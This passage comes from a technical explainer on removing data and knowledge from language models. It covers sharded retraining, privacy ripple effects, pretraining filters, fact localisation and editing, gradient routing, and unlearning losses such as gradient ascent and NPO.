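With 20 shards, one deletion therefore retrains 5% of the system. If the developer saves up *K* requests and handles them together, the expected share to retrain with *S* shards is approximately

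*share* = 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

Ten random deletions among 20 shards affect, on average, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ of the shards, or about 40%, so about 8 of the 20 models need retraining. Sixty deletions affect about 95%, or 19 models. This agrees with the team's finding that sharding stops saving time once there are about three deletion requests per shard.

Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developer divides each shard into slices, trains on the first, saves a checkpoint, trains on the first two, saves again, and so on. To delete a record from the thirtieth slice, the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved before that slice was added and continues from there. The average saving is limited because the later steps use the most data and are repeated most often. With *R* slices, one deletion requires on average 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of the shard's full training, so however many slices there are,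 deletion is on average at most 1.5 times as fast as retraining the whole shard.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested a system with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a simple task with shopping records, it handled 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on images of house numbers it handled 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both tasks. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 kinds of image, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of images with the correct label among its top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

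### Why developers of large models don't use shards

The main obstacle, as the ImageNet result suggests, is that a model trained on a twentieth of the data is weaker, and on hard tasks a vote among weak models doesn't make up the difference. Language models improve with more weights and more data, which Liu notes is a reason not to split either. Twenty full-sized models would also need about twenty times as much computing as one to generate each token.

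Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call sharded training rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training pipeline and far more storage. For example, 20 shards of 50 slices each require 1,000 saved checkpoints. A developer that has already trained a model in the ordinary way would have to train it again from scratch to use shards.

The formula for how much retraining a deletion requires also assumes that each record is in only one shard, but web text can contain many copies of the same page. If a corpus contains 20 copies of a page from successive crawls and the developer assigns them to 20 shards at random, about 13 shards will contain at least one copy. With 100 copies, nearly all 20 shards will. Grouping near-identical pages into one shard would help, but it would miss articles that report the same fact in different words.

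*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves the exact guarantee only for requests that don't depend on the published model. But people may ask for deletion because they have seen a model produce their data. The developer then retrains the models that drew complaints and keeps the ones that didn't. Fresh training involves no such selection, so the resulting system's distribution can differ from that of a freshly trained one. The paper restores a guarantee for such requests by modifying the method so that the shards are chosen independently of one another.

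Sharding is more realistic for fine-tuning. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model already trained on ImageNet and split only the new data into ten shards, accuracy on the new task fell by about 4 points. But the deletion guarantee did not cover the data used to train the starting model, and in a language model most of the memorised text would come from that data.

Liu suggests that companies could instead collect deletion requests and fulfil them together at the next regular retraining. This would spread the cost of retraining over many requests, but it works only if the company trains the next version from scratch. Researchers have therefore tried approximate unlearning, which changes a finished model without an exact guarantee that the data's influence is gone, and training methods that confine content to chosen weights.

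### Facts that survive an exact deletion

A newspaper can list its own articles, but it can't list every quotation, summary and forum post based on them. Even deleting every exact copy of a text doesn't always stop a model from reproducing it word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and others deleted sequences from the training data and retrained their models, which could still complete many of the sequences.

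Facts are even harder to delete, because documents can imply a fact without stating it. A notice of a house sale and an announcement of a second marriage might together reveal a divorce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several lines of research suggesting that language models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. Models can also learn a skill from small fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

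### Removing some records exposes others

Deleting some people's data can also change what a model reveals about people who never requested deletion. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this with image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They used a membership inference attack to measure how exposed each picture was in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled pictures. The attack guesses whether a picture was in a model's training data by comparing the model's confidence with that of other models, some trained on the picture and some not.

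The team ranked the pictures, deleted the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the other 45,000. They set the attack so strictly that it wrongly flagged only one unseen picture in 10,000. Before the deletion, it identified 1.5% of all the training pictures but only 0.1% of the 45,000 the team planned to keep. Deleting the other 5,000 should therefore have made the attack 15 times less successful. After retraining, however, it identified 0.6% of the remaining pictures. The team describes this as a twofold improvement, though the rounded figures give 2.5.

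Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, since removing one layer of exposed records reveals another. They ruled out several explanations:

- Measurement noise was negligible. Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures were the same in both.
- The smaller dataset was not responsible, because deleting 5,000 random pictures left the attack about as successful as before.
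- Duplicates were not responsible either. The effect remained after the team removed 5,275 duplicate pictures.
- Freed capacity was an unlikely cause. When the team replaced the deleted pictures with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from another dataset, which should have used up any spare room, the effect persisted.

The remaining explanation is that how unusual an example is depends on the rest of the data. A photograph of a rare type of aeroplane may be unremarkable while the data contains stranger pictures. Once those are removed, it becomes one of the oddest left, and the model has to memorise it individually to classify it correctly.

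In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in a language model similar to the one in image classifiers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia passages to which they had added email addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron. Each address appeared once. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and recorded which addresses it wrote.

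Next they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again and repeated the same prompts. The new model wrote addresses that the first one had not. The team had to delete and retrain four times before the prompts produced nothing new. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. To check that this wasn't chance, they trained five more models without deleting anything. Each of these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

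The first model had already assigned the newly exposed addresses higher probabilities than addresses that no model ever produced, so they had probably been close to extractable from the start. This suggests that a developer who deletes the records a test extracts should also delete, or at least check, those that were nearly extracted.

Adding records can also expose people. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses and each later one on a tenth more than the one before. When text was generated by sampling, the model trained on all the addresses produced up to about 7.5 times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. This is compatible with the deletion result, because removing records can reduce the total number of people exposed while still exposing some who were safe before.

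The models may have guessed some of these addresses. Company addresses often follow a pattern such as first name, dot, last name, and a model that has learned the pattern could produce a real address by combining common names. The team confirmed that the original models didn't write the addresses when given the same prompts, but those models hadn't learned the pattern from fine-tuning. Counting how often the fine-tuned models wrote real Enron addresses that weren't in their data would show how many correct addresses to expect from guessing.

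### Addresses that appear only later

Borkar and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved throughout fine-tuning. Some addresses could not be extracted at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them but could be extracted later, even though they never appeared in the training data again. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses in their experiments. Late in training, it was more common than immediate memorisation.

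An address usually emerged because the model later trained on text that shared part of it, such as a first name. The team found 177 cases, removed the text with overlapping names from the stretch of training just before each address emerged, and repeated that stretch. All but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. In a smaller test, they replaced the later text with other random passages, and four addresses emerged in only about 36% of trials on average, so their emergence was not inevitable.

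A company that uses extraction tests to decide whose data to delete may miss some people. An address that no test extracts today may become extractable after the next round of fine-tuning, even if the new data has nothing to do with its owner. The experiments used small amounts of fine-tuning data, and the effect may be weaker in a large pretraining run, where memory of a single mention usually fades. But Borkar and colleagues saw similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, which are newer than GPT-2 XL.

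### Filtering a whole topic before pretraining

Deleting individual documents fails when other documents repeat their content. A developer who can describe the unwanted content in advance can instead filter out everything on the topic, including paraphrases. This approach has worked best for specialised scientific knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they used harmless facts from related fields as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers. They then used a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the topic, to decide which training documents with at least two of these terms to discard. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of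 the terms, about 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for the final stage.

They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The table compares an unfiltered model with three filtered ones. In the multiple-choice test, the model saw all four answers. In the separate-answer test, the team scored each answer on its own, so the model couldn't compare them. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

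| Filter | Topic, multiple choice | Topic, separate answers | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Key terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Key terms only, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Key terms and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when each answer was scored separately. They still beat chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they had learned tricks for choosing among options. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test, so O'Brien and colleagues had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

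Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. Filtering therefore adds little computing for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but one who has already finished would need another full training run.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because useful documents often contain a little unwanted text. An article about growing vegetables indoors may mention food poisoning. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as the topic to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. Their models had up to 1.8 billion weights. In their strongest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict it.

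When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

Both kinds of filter also damaged knowledge of biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of about 1 billion weights. Document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 and to biology questions by 0.44. Token filtering raised them by 3.04 and 1.01. In both cases, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine, while general knowledge barely changed. Some of the damage to related knowledge therefore occurs because medical documents also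 teach biology, not because finished weights are altered.

Whether filtering works also depends on how it is done. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions one filter that proved ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering by topic is of limited use for removing information about a person's private life, because such information has no specialised vocabulary. Discarding every page that mentions the person's name would also remove pages about other people with the same name, and would miss pages that identify the person in some other way.

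### How well the gap holds under later training

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on unrelated Wikipedia text to check that knowledge of the filtered topic was missing, not merely suppressed. The fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic, but it quickly restored knowledge that the team had suppressed in unfiltered models after pretraining. This is consistent with the filtered models never having learned the material.

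A filtered model can still learn the topic from new text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the topic, over about 10,000 steps. They report that these models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, and expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power.

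Glarou and Jaggi's results look far less reassuring. Their document-filtered model with about 1 billion weights caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about 0.0005% of the amount used in pretraining. With token filtering, catching up took 230,000 tokens.

The two teams measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model can learn quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on specific facts. The unfiltered model in the newer study was also small and probably knew little medicine, so it was easy to match. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could apply both measures to them.

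Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow relearning. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the discarded medical documents. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its loss on general text was only slightly higher. The advantage was about threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

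### Content supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers on the filtered topic and asked each with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining could make the models fail even with the abstract, but none of the combinations the team tested worked when a model was both fine-tuned on the topic and given the abstract.

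Many assistants now search the web before they answer. Even if a company deleted the article about the divorce and retrained its model perfectly, the assistant could still find the article online and summarise it. To prevent that, the company would also have to block the page in its search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this ability. A company could keep sensitive scientific material in a separate database and let its model retrieve from it only for trusted users. An administrator could then delete a record from the database without retraining the model.

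## Where facts are stored and why related facts are damaged

A developer who finds unwanted content in a finished model must either filter the training data and retrain, or change the weights directly. Changing the weights to remove one fact often damages others. A simple mathematical account of how a network might store facts explains why.

### A layer as an associative memory

A language model passes text through a series of layers, often several dozen. Inside a layer, each token is a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token separately.

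Many researchers treat the MLP as an associative memory, which maps keys to values. A key is the vector for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and its value is a vector that encodes what the model has learned about that subject. Multiplying the weight matrix *W* by the key gives the value. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) showed that shallow networks can store facts this way almost as efficiently as possible.

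Suppose *W* holds two facts whose keys, *k*₁ and *k*₂, each have length 1 and overlap by 0.6. (The overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for orthogonal ones, which are at right angles.) An engineer deletes the first fact with

*W′* = *W* − (*W k*₁) *k*₁ᵀ

The last term multiplies the first fact's value by the overlap between *k*₁ and whatever key comes in. For *k*₁ itself the overlap is 1, so the output becomes zero. For the second key,

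*W′k*₂ = *W k*₂ − 0.6 × *W k*₁

so its output loses 0.6 times the first fact's value. If the keys were orthogonal, the second output would not change.

The effect depends on whether the values are related. If the two subjects are colleagues and the value is their shared employer, the second output falls to 40% of its former strength, but the model may still give the right answer when the values are unrelated.

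A better edit would subtract along a direction that overlaps with *k*₁ but not with *k*₂. With two keys such a direction always exists, unless the keys point the same way. In a full memory it may not, because a layer with *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* independent keys and can store many more facts than that. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) puts the limit for a simple linear layer at the number of facts *p* for which

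*p* × ln *p* = *d*²/2

A memory with 4,096 dimensions can hold about 630,000 facts, or roughly 150 for every independent key. When it is that full, it can still recall its facts, but an engineer can't delete one exactly without disturbing others.

The example is simplified. Real MLPs are not linear, a model has many layers that may hold overlapping information, and the key for a subject changes with the surrounding words. The value may also contain everything the layer stores about a person, so deleting it would remove facts about their career along with the divorce. Most unlearning methods adjust weights throughout the model by further training, without calculating any key.

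The picture does match real models in one respect, which is that the association runs in only one direction. The matrix turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris" but does not turn "Paris" into "Eiffel Tower". This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". If a model has learned a fact in both directions, a developer may have to remove each direction separately.

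### Evidence for a location

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for stored facts. They ran a model three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the normal run, the model answered "Seattle". In the second, they added noise to the subject's name ("The Space Needle"), which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal signal from the normal run. If this made the correct answer more likely again, that signal carried information about the fact.

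Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the signal in one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs mattered much more than attention.

The team then wrote new facts at this site. Their method, ROME, calculates a key for the subject and a value that produces the new answer. It links the two by changing the weights of a single MLP, with a correction that limits interference with other keys. In a standard test, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

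*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same site in all four models traced, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. One of the four started from another's weights, so the four results are not fully independent.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) narrowed the search to single neurons, the individual units of an MLP. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they looked for the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most consistently to varied prompts about it. In 99% of cases, that neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. When they multiplied the Barack Obama neuron's activity by −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 people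 and places, but the evidence from six other models was weaker.

This is the best evidence so far for a precise location, but the neuron controls access to all the stored facts about a person, not to any single fact. Suppressing it blocks recall of all of them, though they may remain in other weights.

### Evidence against a location

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing where a fact is stored barely helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, then edited each one with ROME at several different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. Tracing was of little more use for erasing facts than for replacing them.

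ROME worked well at almost every layer, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact is gone.

Tracing can also place the same fact in different layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The paper gives only a few such examples.

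Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to recall a fact. They ran the subject's name through only selected layers and gave the skipped layers signals from a different subject. On average, recalling a fact took about five of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and seven of the 36 in Qwen3 8B, and the layers were often not adjacent. For about 80% of facts in each model, they found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, usually deeper in the network.

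A removal method that disables the main route could therefore leave a backup route intact. Hochman and colleagues caution that models may not use these backups in normal operation. Researchers could delete a fact along its main route and test whether the second route still produces it.

The results on single neurons and on multiple layers are compatible if an early neuron identifies the person and several layers then supply the details. Running both tests on Qwen2.5-7B, where the single-neuron effects are clearest, would show whether this explanation is right.

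### Edits that don't reach implied facts

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. The RippleEdits benchmark (2024) tests for such consequences, which usually don't follow. *SUIT* (2025) reports that after 100 single edits, three editing methods got 19–26% of the logically implied facts right. All three scored zero on one type of question that combines the edited fact with another.

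Later results are similar. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME scored 0.145 on RippleEdits with Qwen2.5-7B, and a newer editor, AlphaEdit, scored 0.168. Retrieving the new fact and putting it in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored 0.438. The model can evidently draw more of these conclusions when the fact is in the prompt than after an edit, so part of the problem is how editing stores the fact.

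One reason is that a model's layers run in order. To name the country of the Eiffel Tower's architect, a model first has to identify the architect, and it may do so only after the layer that holds the edited fact about that person has run. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a version of ROME that writes the fact into several layers. Accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled, rising by 15.5 percentage points, but only to about 32%.

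Another approach is to edit the related facts too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a score 9.4% higher than the best earlier method on 200 multi-step cases. This approach requires a list of the related facts, which is hard to compile when they are scattered across the web.

These failures leave clues to the information a person wants removed. For example, a developer might edit a model to deny that a man is divorced, but the model might still describe his former wife's second wedding.

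### Damage from many edits

In the two-key example, one deletion removes something from every overlapping key. With older methods, these losses add up to serious harm over thousands of edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tracked language-understanding scores during 20,877 successive edits. With four earlier editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, scores fell to almost zero within about 4,000 edits. A new method that limits the growth of the weights kept most scores stable to the end.

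Other teams report similar progress. *HiEdit* (2026) describes a method that continues to perform well through 20,000 edits, while the methods it was compared with declined sharply after 5,000. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), editing methods that ignore previous edits damaged the model's language understanding within a few hundred edits, but a method that gives the same result as making all the edits at once preserved it after 10,000.

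*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the decline to distortion of the dominant directions in the weight matrices, on which general ability depends. But interference doesn't always accumulate. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that early edits can make later ones more likely to succeed if the updates are scaled suitably.

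The collapse of general ability therefore seems to come from flaws in particular methods and to be largely fixable. The loss of individual facts is a separate problem, because a model could forget thousands of them and still do well on a test of language understanding.

### Popular and rare facts

A fact that appears on thousands of pages should have more connections to other knowledge than one that appears once. In *The Silence of the Facts*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes widely repeated facts harder to remove. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 11,600 questions about real people, places and works, then tried to remove the answers to either the 10% of questions whose subjects had the most-viewed Wikipedia pages or the 10% whose subjects had the least-viewed.

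The table shows how much of the correct answers the 8-billion-parameter model still produced after two kinds of unlearning. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, and NPO is a gentler variant. Before unlearning, every figure was at least 96%.

| Method and target | Targeted facts | Other facts, same subjects | Other facts, same answers | All retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, rare | 63.3% | 83.6% | 76.5% | 86.7% |
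| Gradient ascent, popular | 19.1% | 31.8% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| NPO, rare | 76.3% | 95.2% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| NPO, popular | 41.1% | 77.3% | 83.4% | 83.1% |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove from larger models and that removing them damages related knowledge, while rare facts can be removed more cleanly. The table supports the claim about related knowledge, but it doesn't show that popular facts are harder to remove, since both methods removed more of them than of the rare ones. However, two other methods barely affected the popular facts or affected them less than the rare ones. Gradient ascent also affected popular facts less in Gemma 7B, where recall fell from 91% to 85% for popular facts and from 46% to 25% for rare ones.

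Some of the extra damage from unlearning popular facts may occur because more of the targeted facts were forgotten. For each percentage point of targeted facts removed, NPO also removed about 0.27 points of the knowledge meant to be kept when the targets were popular, and 0.26 when they were rare. Gradient ascent removed twice as much of that knowledge for popular targets as for rare ones (0.72 points against 0.36). A fairer test would stop each run once it had removed the same share of the targets.

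The effect of model size is also uncertain. The smaller models had barely learned the rare facts, so the comparison is clear only for the model with 8 billion weights. Even that model knew few of the rare facts before fine-tuning, so the experiment partly compares old knowledge with new.

### How the fact was taught

The wording and layout of the training text also affect removal. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, varying only how the text presented the facts. They then applied the same unlearning methods to each model and scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention on a scale where 0.5 means the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate.

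Facts the models learned from three wordings were harder to remove than facts learned from one. Rewording only the facts to be kept made removal easier, because those facts survived better. Rewording all the facts also improved removal on balance. A fact with three wordings also appears in three texts, so repetition may account for part of these effects.

The layout of the facts made a bigger difference. When each training text stated a single fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a paragraph wove several facts together and the team tried to remove only one or two, scores fell to about 0.5 in nearly every case, which means the methods did not selectively remove the targets at all. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better, and so did removing single facts from paragraphs that gave each fact its own sentence.

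The associative picture may explain why related facts are damaged. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on varied biographies link all of a person's details to the name. If one key retrieves the birthplace, the career and the divorce together, an update aimed at the divorce will also change the rest. Real biographies and news articles usually use the interwoven style that Wu and colleagues found hardest. But they tested only fine-tuned models, and facts from pretraining may behave differently.

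### Whether harmful and harmless knowledge can be separated

Some critics argue that a model has no separate store of harmful knowledge to delete, so unlearning can't make it safe without making it less useful. A programmer needs to understand security flaws to write secure code, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit them. A doctor who knows which drugs interact dangerously also knows how to poison someone.

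A second part of the argument is that a model can infer deleted facts. If facts A and B together imply C, a model that can reason can still work out C after a developer deletes it. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete A or B as well, even though that fact may be useful elsewhere, or weaken the model's reasoning.

The first part is true by definition when the same fact serves both purposes, but how often that happens is an empirical question. The filtering experiments suggest that separation is a matter of degree, since filtering out medicine barely affected general knowledge but damaged knowledge of biology.

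Memorised passages can also be hard to separate from general language ability. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, and other models on random strings of tokens repeated as often. They then switched off the neurons that seemed responsible for the memorised text. Removing the stories harmed the models' general language ability more than removing the random strings did. A story uses the same grammar and vocabulary as other text, so a model can memorise it with the neurons it already uses for ordinary language.

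The evidence is mixed on whether a model can infer a deleted fact from premises that remain. Edited models often miss the consequences of a new fact, so they might also fail to infer a deleted one. Such failures would become less common as models reason better, and a model that can work through a problem step by step may already recover the fact. A direct test would delete C, leave its premises A and B in place, and count how often the model recovers C with and without written reasoning.

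### Training a model for later removal

These difficulties arise in models whose developers let training store knowledge wherever it reduced the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling where knowledge is stored. The developer reserves part of the network for a chosen subject and blocks text on that subject from updating the rest. Deleting the reserved part after training should remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

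Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training treated three groups of text differently:

- Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the remaining text passed through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
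- All other text updated everything, as in ordinary training.

After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The experiment used a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 3.7% of them about biology. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It also kept some knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment that a strict filter removed. Reaching the same general performance took about 5–6% more computing. The deletion was fairly durable. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, as many as with strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU, an unlearning method applied to a finished model.

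The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In a smaller experiment, the team tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The part of the network that remained learned only as much Spanish from this text as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. Once the reserved weights start to specialise, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them. The leakage of Spanish into the rest of the network shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but commercial models are thousands of times larger. The evidence also comes from losses, which measure prediction error, because models this small can't do well enough on tests of specialised knowledge.

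Selective masking partly resolves the critics' objection, because it separates biology from related subjects better than filtering does. But it can't remove a fact for one use and keep it for another. A developer could keep a copy of the model with the reserved weights intact for trusted users, such as medical researchers, but those users could still misuse the knowledge.

Ghosal and colleagues found that models learned more slowly under a stricter form of masking, in which repeated passages could update only the reserved neurons and other text could update only the rest. Removing the reserved neurons then did further harm, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. Their alternative, memorisation sinks, lets every document update a shared set of neurons and a small extra set chosen by the document's identification number. The extra neurons stay off during most other documents,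 so they can store details specific to one document without other text overwriting them. The developer removes all the extra neurons after training.

They tested this with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and unseen ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained on the same repeated data.

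The method needs every copy of a document to have the same number, which the web's many near-copies could make difficult. In small experiments it still worked with errors in 10% of cases, but much less well at 50%. Unlike selective masking, it doesn't require a developer to know in advance which content will be unwanted, but it targets wording rather than facts. If twenty articles report the same divorce in different words, the shared neurons will probably learn about it, because the information recurs across documents.

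## How unlearning methods work

A developer whose model has no reserved weights can still try unlearning, usually through a short round of further training. Its main attraction is that it takes little computing time. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) compared seven methods for unlearning a hazardous topic from a model with 7 billion weights. Training took between 10 and 33 minutes on two graphics processors.

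Most methods minimise a sum of two losses, which the survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, gives as

*total loss* = *forget loss* + *λ* × *retain loss*

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at producing the forget set, and the retain loss stays low as long as the model still does well on the retain set. The number *λ* sets the weight of the retain loss. Some developers use the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set, which can teach the model that text better than it knew it before. Others use the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities, which only keeps the model's predictions on that text close to what they were.

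The forget and retain losses often push the same weights in opposite directions. If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, it largely determines the step. One method in the survey first scales both gradients to the same length, so that a small step can help with both forgetting and retaining.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Training normally raises the probability *p* of each correct token, and this method, called gradient ascent, lowers it.

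The trouble lies in the size of the push. A model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Both procedures push the correct token's score with a strength of

*push* = 1 − *p*

In ordinary training, the push is upward and shrinks as *p* approaches 1, so the model settles. In gradient ascent, the push is downward and grows as *p* falls. It is 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, 0.5 at *p* = 0.5, and 0.99 at *p* = 0.01. The method therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped predicting, and it has no natural stopping point.

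Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they tried to make a model forget two of 200 invented authors, it came closest to a model that had never learned about them after six steps, then deteriorated sharply, even with a retain loss. Models unlearned this way often output gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the right time to stop varied between tasks, and the team found no pattern.

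Much of plain gradient ascent's effect also falls on words that don't carry the information to be removed. In one example from Shkabrii and colleagues, an invented author's father was a florist and his mother was a game developer. Only "florist", "game" and "developer" need to become less likely, but the method also lowers the probability of "was" and "a". *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes variants that give each token its own weight to limit this damage.

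### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to make the push fade. Its forget loss is

*loss* = (2/*b*) × ln(1 + (*p*/*r*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives to a whole answer in the forget set, *r* is the probability the original model gave it, and *b* is a positive number the developer chooses. The resulting gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by

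*weight* = 2*p*^*b* / (*p*^*b* + *r*^*b*)

At the start *p* equals *r*, so the weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With *b* = 1, the weight is 0.18 when *p* has fallen to a tenth of *r*, and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth.

In a simple classifier, gradient ascent provably moves the weights away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also keeps moving them away, but more slowly, and eventually each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds only a roughly constant distance.

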